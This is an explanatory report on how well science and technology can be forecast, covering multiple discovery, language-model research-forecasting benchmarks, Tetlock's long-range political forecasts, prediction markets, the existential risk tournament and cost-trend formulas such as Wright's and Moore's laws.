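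But chance can produce a similar pattern. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 184 apples have two men reaching for them, 61 have three and 15 have four. The proportions are close to those in Merton's study of 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three and 17 had four. But in Price's model, nobody reaches for 368 of the apples. A long list of multiple discoveries is therefore compatible with researchers missing more than a third of what they could have found.

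Such lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made, so they can't show how common multiples are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers. 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project, and Clancy estimates from this that the risk is about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers submit their results to a confidential database before publication, more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. From 1998 to 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, equal to about 0.02% of the patents granted on applications from roughly the same period.

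These figures are far below what a strong theory of inevitability would suggest. If the chance of someone else making a discovery stays at 2–3% a year, the chance over ten years is only 18–26%. Clancy points out that important ideas probably attract more competitors. If the annual chance were 10%, a figure he uses for illustration, the ten-year chance would be 65%.

Researchers compete over ideas that already look important, such as the structure of a human protein that many others have studied. Clancy concludes that the ideas that could easily have gone undiscovered are those whose importance people see only afterwards, because few researchers are looking for them. Multiple discovery is therefore better evidence that milestones are inevitable than that fundamental advances are.

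Some fundamental advances were made by more than one team, though. Michaël Bikard, who studies pairs of near-identical papers, writes in INSEAD Knowledge that three simultaneous discoveries won the Nobel Prize in medicine, in 1975, 1993 and 2019. The 1993 prize was for split genes. In 1977 two American teams found that a gene's instructions can be in separate pieces, with stretches between them that the cell cuts out. Most biologists had assumed that genes were continuous. Both teams looked at a virus's genetic material under an electron microscope, using a recently developed way of binding RNA to DNA. The discovery was probably close to inevitable once several laboratories were using that method, but in 1967 biologists had neither the method nor a reason to look for split genes.

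### Why "inevitable" gives so little warning

A summary of Ogburn and Thomas's paper on AcaWiki, a site that summarises academic papers, describes inventions as inevitable once the preconditions exist but "unknowable in advance". For example, the list that Ogburn's own group made in 1937 omitted the jet engine and radar, even though different people or teams were already developing each of them independently. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany were separately working on jet engines.

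The warning is short partly because the last thing an advance requires often becomes available only shortly before it. Harwit found that astronomers discovered most new phenomena within five years of the technique that revealed them, so ten years before a discovery the technique usually did not exist.

In other cases, an advance comes decades after all its obvious ingredients are available. One example is the maser, a device that amplifies microwaves and led to the laser. The writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, cites the historian Joan Bromberg's finding that the maser's scientific and technological predecessors had been in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. Two physicists in Moscow, Nikolay Basov and Alexander Prokhorov, developed the same idea independently at about the same time. That the idea emerged in two places at once after such a long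 wait suggests that something else had changed. Wartime work on radar had probably taught many physicists to handle microwaves. A forecaster in 1940 might well have left that experience off a list of what a maser required.

It is also hard to prove that an invention was inevitable, because nobody can rerun history. *Progression of the Inevitable*, an online essay by Kelly, reports that historians have named 23 people who invented electric light bulbs before Thomas Edison. That is strong evidence that the bulb did not depend on Edison. But a forecaster also needs to know when an invention will arrive, and the number of inventors does not show that.

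Periods when researchers are isolated from each other come closest to a rerun of history. American and Soviet mathematicians had limited contact during the Cold War. Clancy describes how the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years, then found in 1990 that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on that kind of problem. Nobody he had asked in the US knew how to help, even though the methods could be found, since Soviet researchers had found them.

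### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke divided experts' mistaken denials into two types. In a failure of nerve, the expert has the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. Clarke's examples, quoted in The Technium, include Newcomb's dismissal of powered flight and the scientists who mocked space travel after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, Robert Goddard and Hermann Oberth had worked out its basic equations. In a failure of imagination, the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered.

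Clarke's example of the second type is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who said in the 1830s that people would never learn what stars are made of. In 1859, two years after Comte's death, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that each chemical element leaves its own pattern of lines in the spectrum. Astronomers soon identified elements in the stars. He did not blame Comte for failing to imagine the spectroscope, the instrument that made this possible.

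Failures of nerve mostly affect milestone forecasts, where the goal and the means are already known, so a careful expert can correct the mistake by redoing the calculation. Failures of imagination concern fundamental advances, which depend on a fact that even a careful expert cannot derive from the existing ones. The most an expert can do is avoid the word "never" and leave some probability for methods nobody has thought of, as Comte could have done without inventing the spectroscope.

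The boundary is less clear than Clarke suggests. He wrote that all the basic facts of flight were available when Newcomb dismissed it, but Newcomb lacked some that the Wright brothers' experiments supplied, so his mistake was not only a failure of nerve. Clarke also chose only cases in which the sceptics were wrong.

Clarke also drew up lists of expected and unexpected inventions. According to The Technium, he seems to have asked whether a brilliant inventor such as Leonardo da Vinci would have understood each device. Kelly applied the same test to later inventions and concluded that the unexpected ones often use invisible forces, such as radio waves. The test is a poor guide to what experts expect over ten years. Television would have baffled Leonardo, but the engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton outlined an electronic version in 1908, well before anyone had built one.

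### Predicting new links between ideas

Some researchers have tried to predict discoveries by looking for statistical patterns in millions of published papers. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 papers on AI and machine learning. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of the same paper. The paper compares ten methods for predicting which unlinked pairs would become linked one, three or five years later.

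The best method reached an AUC of 0.93, meaning that it ranks a random pair that researchers later linked above a random pair that they did not 93% of the time. The AUC was above 0.995 for pairs that appeared together in at least three later papers. But researchers linked only about 1–3% of the candidate pairs, so even a method with a high AUC can raise many false alarms.

Gu and Krenn (2024), in *Forecasting high-impact research topics via machine learning on evolving knowledge graphs*, extended the approach to more than 21 million papers. They also predicted which new pairs would receive the most citations, and reported an AUC above 0.9 in most experiments.

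These scores show that much of what researchers do next follows from what they are already doing. The strongest methods in the 2022 comparison used measures such as how many links each concept already had and how close two concepts were in the network. These methods are good at predicting that a popular technique will spread to a neighbouring problem, but they can't predict a concept that is missing from the list. Krenn and colleagues took their list from papers published up to 2020, so a forecast starting in 2016 could include terms that nobody had used by then, revealing in advance that those concepts would exist.

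Every prediction in *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (2026) joins two named concepts, which the paper presents as an advantage because an expert can check it. This is useful for choosing a research project, but it restricts the "breakthroughs" to combinations of things people can already name. *FOS* (2025) describes a partial exception, a method by Angelo Salatino and colleagues for spotting new topics before the field formally recognises them. The method looks for changes in how existing research areas relate to each other, so it can detect a new topic only after work on it has begun.

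### Can language models predict research results?

Language models can make more detailed predictions, and researchers tested several in 2025 and 2026. The easiest task to score is choosing between two ideas that people have already had. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers gave a model descriptions of two methods and asked which would do better on standard tests. A specially trained version of GPT-4.1 with access to earlier papers was right 77% of the time. On a set of questions about language processing, it scored 64%, against 49% for human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar training can match or beat much larger ones at this kind of choice.

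Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) covered more of science in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into four kinds of question and gave them to six models. The table gives the best result for each kind of question, using only advances made public after the model's training data ended.

| What the model had to predict | Best result | Simple comparison |
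|---|---|---|
| Whether the advance would happen | 53% correct | 57% by always answering "no" |
| Which of several methods would work | 79% correct | 25% by guessing |
| When it would become public | 0.50 out of 1 | 0.58 by always giving the average date |
| A workable method, in its own words | 5.0 out of 10 | |

One question was whether researchers would show by December 2025 that an unusual type of opioid could strengthen the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no and, when asked for a date, gave November 2029. The result became public in December 2025.

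The poor scores on whether an advance would happen are not clear evidence that the future is unpredictable. GPT-5.4 was right about 50% of the time even on advances from before its training data ended, so the need for foresight was not the only thing that made the questions hard. Many of the false statements were slightly altered versions of true ones. The models also tended to predict dates that were too late, partly because of the study's design, in which every dated advance had happened by March 2026. If Wu and colleagues had included advances that had not yet happened, some of the predicted dates might have proved too early. The average date used in the comparison was also not known beforehand.

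The 79% is impressive, but it overstates how well the models predict methods, because the correct method was among the options. When the models had to propose a method themselves, their answers seldom matched what researchers did. GPT-5.4, the strongest model, scored 3.3 out of 10 for how closely its proposals matched the researchers' methods, though the proposals were usually plausible.

Ajith, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *PreScience*, asked models to write the title and abstract of a future AI paper. They gave the models the earlier papers that had most influenced the real paper, so the models did not have to predict which work it would build on. The best system scored 5.9 out of 10 for similarity to the real paper, while submitting one of those earlier papers scored 4.3. The researchers also tried to predict which topics would gain or lose attention over about a year, but the best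 methods explained less than a fifth of the variation. When they had a system generate a year of imaginary papers, these were less varied than real ones and became steadily less novel compared with what the system had already written.

Vague answers are a problem here too. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models proposed up to five ideas for each of 624 cases, and other models judged whether later papers had realised them. Qwen2.5, an older open model, scored higher than GPT-4.1, but it also made broader forecasts, and Li and colleagues could not tell how much of its lead came from that.

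The longest of these tests had a horizon of five years rather than ten. A model trained only on text from before a certain date could provide a longer test without the wait. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one such model, Talkie, trained on English text published before 1930. Researchers could ask it about the science of 1940. Instructing a modern model to ignore everything after 1930 does not work reliably, because later knowledge still affects its answers. Even with Talkie, though, a researcher who asks about nuclear fission has to describe it, which reveals the idea the model was supposed to predict.

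Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a test that does not reveal the idea to the model beforehand. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes it as removing general relativity from a model's training data, supplying only earlier observations and some consistency requirements, and seeing whether the model finds principles like Einstein's. Hassabis suggested a cutoff of 1911, four years before Einstein completed the theory. A model that succeeded would be like MacIntyre's forecaster, who invented the wheel in the course of trying to predict it.

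## Do good forecasters keep their accuracy over ten years or more?

Experts have beaten simple rules on some political questions as far as 25 years ahead. There is no comparable result for technology, because only the short-range questions, about three years ahead, have so far come due in the main tournament that asked skilled forecasters about it.

### What Expert Political Judgment found

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports forecasts by 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Each answered questions about four countries, two within their specialism and two outside it. The possible answers covered every outcome without overlapping. For example, experts forecast whether the majority party in a country's parliament would lose its majority, keep it or strengthen it two elections later. A random guess among those three answers would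 be right a third of the time, so Tetlock could compare the experts' accuracy with chance.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that the experts in the study struggled to outperform people from other fields, and had trouble beating a rule based on how often leaders, policies and economic indicators had changed before. That is a poor result for people paid for their judgement, but it is not the same as losing to random guesses. Many readers remember the study for showing that experts are useless, a reading the paper rejects. Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers, describes prominent experts as "easily beaten by monkeys throwing darts".

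Tetlock's 2005 results can't support another common claim, that expert forecasts are no better than chance beyond five years, because most of the forecasts he called "long-term" looked only three to five years ahead. Accuracy fell towards chance over that period, but by less than Muehlhauser had assumed from hearing the claim. He also quotes Tetlock as saying there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics or economics ten years ahead, beyond "the excruciatingly obvious", but there was little evidence either way at the time.

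### Nuclear weapons and borders, 25 years on

In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock also asked some longer-range questions, which he and his colleagues could score by 2022. Both times he asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock counted them as experts on a subject if it was central to their work.

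He and his colleagues compared the forecasts with two baselines using Brier scores, where lower is better. A "no change" rule gives every event a probability of zero, so its score equals the share of events that happened. A stronger rule gives every event a probability equal to that share, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997.

| Subject | Horizon | No change | Actual share | Non-experts | Experts |
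|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts' error at ten years was about a third of the error from assuming no change. On average, they gave the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers in that time a 62% chance of doing so, and gave the others 4%. Non-experts gave 44% and 6%. When the experts put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they were not simply more alarmed than everyone else.

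Expertise made no difference to forecasts about borders, although both groups beat both rules. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the engineering of a bomb follows much better-defined principles than the politics of breaking up a country. That is plausible, but two subjects are too few to test it.

Accuracy generally fell as forecasts looked further ahead, but the forecasters' advantage over predicting "no change" did not disappear. On nuclear weapons, they had no advantage at five years and a large one at 25. Predicting no change works well over a few years because there is little time for change, but it works less well as more events happen. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a later article on the same forecasts, reports that the nuclear experts' lead over non-experts grew with the horizon. At 25 years, the experts' AUC for identifying the countries that acquired nuclear weapons was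 0.97, compared with 0.89 for non-experts.

### How far to trust the 25-year result

Only three countries changed their nuclear status between 1988 and 2022. India and Pakistan tested weapons within weeks of each other in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. The forecasters answered dozens of questions, but the result depends heavily on their forecasts for these three countries. Many of the other questions were easy, such as whether Sweden or Brazil would go nuclear. Tetlock and colleagues concede that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

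The paper's answer to the complaint about easy questions is that the experts still score better if only the three countries that went nuclear count as hard cases. This is a weak defence, because anyone who gives higher probabilities will score better on a set in which every event happened. A stronger defence is that the experts also scored better when the set included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, which had aroused suspicion but never tested a bomb.

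The forecasters also worked under poor conditions. They spent about a minute on each country and could only give probabilities in multiples of 10%. Anyone who thought a chance was 3% had to answer 0% or 10%, and 65% of all answers were 0%. Better conditions might have improved the forecasts, but we can't tell from the study by how much.

People also often get the arithmetic of long horizons wrong. If a country has a 20% chance of going nuclear in any five-year period, and the periods are independent, its chance is 36% over ten years (1 − 0.8²) and 67% over 25 years (1 − 0.8⁵). Most forecasters whose first estimate was 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this calculation requires, although the nuclear experts came closest. The smaller increases would be reasonable if the forecasters expected the danger to fade, but Tetlock and colleagues think they more likely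 stayed too close to their first estimate.

Rare disasters could reverse the ranking. In 1997 the nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5%, and non-experts put it at 13%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in those ten years, the experts would have had a worse average score on the nuclear-war questions than non-experts, 0.85 against 0.73. Similarly, people who dismiss an unlikely breakthrough in technology will have the better record until it happens, and a record without any such events can't show whether they were right to dismiss it.

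The averages were more accurate than the typical individual at every horizon, with the biggest gain at 25 years. Averaging helps because estimates that are too high and too low partly cancel out, but it can't correct an error that everyone shares.

Even the nuclear questions provide little evidence about how well people forecast new technology. Engineers had known how to build an atomic bomb since 1945, so the forecasters were judging which governments would build and test one. These were milestone forecasts about the spread of an existing technology, which depends as much on politics as on engineering.

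### The Good Judgment Project

Tetlock's next large study involved far more people but much shorter horizons. From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies held a forecasting tournament on world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won it by recruiting thousands of volunteers, training some of them, and forming teams of those with the best records, who became known as superforecasters.

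Most of the forecasts looked one to six months ahead, according to Muehlhauser. Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). If the same ratio held over longer periods, which nobody has shown, superforecasters would be as reliable ten years ahead as ordinary forecasters are two years ahead.

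Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improves accuracy by 8–12% and choosing superforecasters by 25–40%, but both figures come from short-range questions. AI systems have since reached a similar standard on such questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

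Short-range skill depends partly on habits that should also help over ten years, such as starting from how often similar events have happened. It also depends on following the news and updating a forecast as the date approaches, which someone who has to commit today to a forecast for 2036 can't do.

### A million forecasts

In October 2026 the psychologist Michael Gilead and colleagues published a much larger study in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. According to Blizovsky's *Tel Aviv University Study* (2026), they checked 1,014,122 forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts covered 12 subjects over a decade. According to the abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), they ranged from hours to years ahead and were well calibrated overall.

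The forecasts were less reliable on some important subjects. Blizovsky reports that they overestimated the chances of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated them in elections. In *The Researcher Who Checked a Million Bets* (Globes, 2026), Gilead says that security events the market gave a 75% chance happened about 63% of the time. He also found that people were better at forecasting war than peace, which he attributes to wishful thinking.

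About 80% of the questions concerned sport and economics, so the good overall result depends mostly on them. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which examines Kalshi and Polymarket, warns that combining subjects can hide large differences in calibration. A technology planner therefore needs the technology figures, broken down by horizon, more than the overall average.

The data can also contain hardly any ten-year forecasts, because Metaculus, the oldest of the four sites, opened in 2015 and the others started in 2020 or later. Gilead told Globes that accuracy fell as events became more distant.

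An earlier version of the study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract claims only that the forecasts gave informative estimates of how likely events were. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, because good calibration alone doesn't show much foresight.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

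One tournament asked skilled forecasters and specialists the same questions about technology. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a US research group that Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. The participants included superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts, because they wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds.

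The participants answered 172 questions, 38 of which had outcomes by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results. The table compares the forecasts about AI and climate technology with the outcomes. For AI, it shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems achieved.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
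|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Reached in July 2025 |
| MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | Score achieved |
| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% | Score achieved |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | Score achieved |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 a kilogram | $3.50 a kilogram | $7.50 a kilogram |
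| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Averaged over the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results a 9.7% chance and experts gave them 24.6%. A forecast of 2.3% for the Olympiad gold gets a Brier score of 0.95, and one of 8.6% gets 0.84. Four surprises in the same direction are less likely to be bad luck than one, although the same improvements in language models contributed to all four.

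These were failures to foresee how quickly AI would reach known goals. The Olympiad is a yearly competition, and the three tests already existed in 2022.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI because they expected faster progress, but the same tendency made them do worse on climate technology. Their forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, while the superforecasters' was 32 times too high. The AI results alone therefore don't show that specialists foresee technology better. Gilead's markets, unlike the tournament's participants on AI, tended to overestimate the chances of technological events, so forecasters don't always err in the same direction.

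Across all questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would fall at about the third percentile of tournament participants.

However, individual participants were no more accurate than simple rules that assumed no change or extended current trends. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, and the simple rules work well for both. "No change" would still have been a bad forecast for the AI tests, because scores on them rose so much. A rule can therefore have the best average score and still be badly wrong in the field that changes most.

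The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the "no change" rule, and it did not beat the trend rule. Taking the median could not correct the AI forecasts, because both groups had erred in the same direction.

### Does a good short-range record help to choose long-range forecasters?

The tournament's organisers hoped early results would show whose views about the distant future deserved more trust. They compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 questions with that person's estimates of various risks by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. People who expected a catastrophe were about as accurate at short-range forecasting as people who didn't.

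This does not prove that short-range skill is useless over longer periods. The organisers could compare accuracy only with opinions about 2100, and nobody knows yet which of those opinions are right. Having just 38 questions, many of them about events that few people expected, also makes it hard to separate the most skilled participants from the lucky ones.

Similarly, in Tetlock's nuclear forecasts, the experts had a better record than non-experts and expected less risk of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years, but the two groups gave almost the same estimates for 50 and 100 years. The experts' better record therefore did not help to choose between the two groups' longer forecasts.

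The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and should provide a better test, because researchers will then be able to check whether the people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. The questions cover the cost of hydrogen, the growth of solar and wind power, and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

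That will still be short of ten years. Until longer results arrive, the best evidence about ten-year forecasts comes from political questions, and the best evidence about technology covers about three years. People who forecast national borders well may not be able to forecast a laboratory's progress, and even accurate technology forecasts over three years don't show that someone can foresee what will happen after methods change.

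## Are the failures due to the method or to the field?

Both the method and the field contribute to the failures. Simple formulas have forecast energy costs more accurately than experts did, so part of the failure came from the method. But the same formula can predict the timing of progress far more precisely for computer chips than for aluminium, and forecasters in medicine often have no trend to extend.

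Researchers can measure the effect of the method by comparing the accuracy of different methods on the same quantities, and the effect of the field by comparing the accuracy of one method across many fields. Few of the older studies allow either comparison.

### Experts and formulas on the same energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests two kinds of forecast on six energy technologies with recorded costs. The first kind comes from expert elicitations, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of likely future costs. The second uses four formulas to extend the costs recorded up to a past date. The paper checks both kinds against actual costs in 2019, over horizons of up to ten years.

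The formulas' central forecasts were closer to the actual cost than the experts' were for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre involved in the work. Each forecast also came with a range that should have contained the actual cost nine times out of ten, and the formulas' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that earlier reviews found experts similarly overconfident.

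But both methods underestimated how fast costs would fall for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suspect that government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector. If so, the same policies could have helped several of the technologies at once, and the six are not independent tests. The comparison also leaves out technologies too new to have a cost record, for which experts are often the only source.

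Other forecasts of energy costs have been too cautious. In 2020, wind specialists expected costs in 2050 to be about half what specialists had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which together implied a battery price of around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Battery packs reached roughly that price in 2024.

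The paper on trucks recommends a formula instead, in which the price falls by 28% every time total production doubles. It reports that production has been growing by 60% a year and forecasts a price of $27 in 2050. But at that growth rate, production would double more than 17 times by 2050 and the price would fall to about 30 cents, less than the raw materials cost. The $27 forecast therefore depends on a judgement about when growth will slow, which can't be derived from the trend.

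### How large an error to expect

A forecast is more useful if it comes with a reliable estimate of its own error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived such an estimate from a simple model. In the model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes every year by a fixed amount plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + *μ* + shock

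Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. The drift, *μ*, is the trend, which is negative when costs fall. The standard deviation of the shocks, *K*, measures their typical size. Logarithms turn equal percentage changes into equal steps, so a cost that halves twice takes two steps of the same size. The effects of a shock last, so if a shortage of silicon raises the price of solar panels this year, next year's fall starts from the higher price.

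A forecaster who has seen *m* yearly changes can take their average as the drift and extend it for *h* years. New shocks then build up, and each year adds *K*² to the expected squared error, which makes *hK*² in total. The forecaster's estimate of the drift is also slightly wrong. Its expected squared error is *K*²/*m*, and extending the estimate for *h* years multiplies this by *h*². Adding the two parts gives:

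expected squared error = *K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly price changes up to 2013, when panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity. They estimated a drift of −0.10 and shocks of 0.15. The central forecast for 2023 is 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 10), or $0.30. The expected squared error is 0.15² × (10 + 10²/33), or 0.29, and its square root is 0.54. Since e^0.54 is about 1.7, the price has roughly a two-in-three chance of being within a factor of 1.7 of the forecast, between $0.18 and $0.52. The 95% range is $0.10 to $0.89.

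That range is too narrow, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for this, the 95% range widens to between $0.07 and $1.29 a watt, and there is about an 8% chance that panels will cost more in 2023 than in 2013. By the end of 2023, panels were selling for well under $0.30 a watt, which was below the central forecast but within the range. The price was unlikely to fall outside such a wide range, but a planner in 2013 could still have learned from it that solar panels would probably become much cheaper.

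Farmer and Lafond tested the method on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They made more than 6,000 forecasts as if from various dates in the past, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the corrected formula predicts. However, they had started with 66 technologies and used the full record to drop 13 that had not clearly become cheaper, including crude oil and nuclear power. A forecaster at the time would not have had that record. The method works well for technologies that turned out to become cheaper, but someone in 1970 might easily have expected nuclear power to be one of them.

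### Moore's law and Wright's law

Farmer and Lafond's model is a version of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, perhaps because manufacturers learn by making things. Moore's law is cost = *B*e^(−*at*), where *t* is time, and Wright's law is cost = *Bx*^(−*w*), where *x* is the total amount produced so far.

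The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law could matter a great deal to a government. If everyone stops buying a technology, it will keep getting cheaper under Moore's law but not under Wright's. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws and four other rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but only slightly better than Moore's.

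The two laws perform so similarly because production usually grows at a steady rate too. If total production doubles every three years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by 20% every three years, as it would under Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so switching from one to the other seldom corrects a bad forecast. Wright's law also requires a forecast of production to predict the cost on a particular date.

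Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas such as Moore's law and Wright's law. A more elaborate formula that combined those two laws fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the main comparison. So when a forecaster extends a trend, accuracy depends much less on the formula than on the technology.

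Forecasters still have to decide which data to use. *The structure of technological learning* examines this problem for electrolysers, machines that use electricity to make hydrogen from water. A forecaster can assume that manufacturers everywhere learn from each other, or that each region and design improves separately. Both assumptions are defensible, but they can lead to very different cost forecasts even with the same rate of learning.

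### Why computing is easier to forecast

The table applies the simple version of Farmer and Lafond's formula to ten-year forecasts for four of their technologies. The last column divides the typical error by the yearly trend to show how many years early or late the forecast cost would arrive.

| Technology | Trend over ten years | Typical error in cost | Typical error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|
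| Transistors | 150 times cheaper | Factor of 2.4 | 2 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 90 times cheaper | Factor of 3.9 | 3 years |
| Solar panels | 2.7 times cheaper | Factor of 1.7 | 5 years |
| Aluminium | 18% cheaper | Factor of 1.3 | 14 years |

The cost of aluminium was easier to forecast than the cost of transistors because it changed so little. Nagy and colleagues also got some of their best forecasts for aluminium, beer and refined sugar. But transistor costs fell so steeply that even a large error in the forecast cost shifted the predicted date for reaching a given cost by less than two years. For aluminium, the typical error was larger than the expected change, so a forecaster could not be confident that it would get cheaper.

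This helps explain why computing forecasts came true more often in Albright's study and in Kott and Perconti's. Many were milestone forecasts, such as the widespread use of computers in business. When a machine becomes 100 times cheaper in ten years, people will probably be able to afford it around the expected time, even if the forecaster misjudged the exact cost.

Chip makers could keep such a trend going partly because they had so much practice. They brought out a new generation of chips every two or three years, so they could correct mistakes several times a decade, and they made the same small components by the billion. Reactor builders had far fewer chances to learn, since a nuclear plant can take ten years to build and engineers often have to adapt it to its site. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the US were too low by about a factor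 of three.

Meng and colleagues also made forecasts for 2030 that reflect this difference. Their formulas gave lower costs than the experts did for modular technologies, which consist of many similar units, and higher costs for less modular ones. Comparing these forecasts with actual costs in 2030 will be a useful test.

However, a modular design doesn't necessarily make a technology's adoption predictable. Households can buy solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars one at a time, so these can spread quickly, but how quickly also depends on conditions that vary between countries. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* describes their growth as particularly hard to project. Someone could therefore forecast the price of a heat pump correctly and still be badly wrong about how many people will own one.

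### A 1988 forecast of medicine in 2008

Medicine lacks many of computing's advantages. In 1988 Mike Darwin and Steve Harris published a long forecast of the next 20 years of medicine in *Cryonics*, a magazine about freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Darwin had spent most of a decade in clinical medicine and expected progress to be gradual, because regulators and the public tolerate few mistakes.

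They correctly predicted that surgeons would operate more often through small openings, using tiny cameras, that dentists would replace metal fillings with tough polymers, and that costs would keep rising. But they also predicted many powerful new antibiotics, frequent use of synthetic blood by the late 1990s, a vaccine against tooth decay, and ways to store donor organs for weeks or months. Only a few new antibiotics arrived, and none of the other three was in ordinary use by 2008. A reader who went through the forecast in about 2012 judged it right about the economics, partly right about diagnosis and mostly wrong about everything else. The reader gave a general impression without counting predictions, so this judgment can't be compared with the percentages from larger studies.

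Darwin mostly blames regulation. *Overestimating the Near Future*, published on Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longevity research, reproduces his argument. He says that many of the predicted treatments had worked in the laboratory, at least to some degree, and that companies could have turned them into products by 2000. He thinks regulation in rich countries prevents the fast, competitive development that is normal in computing.

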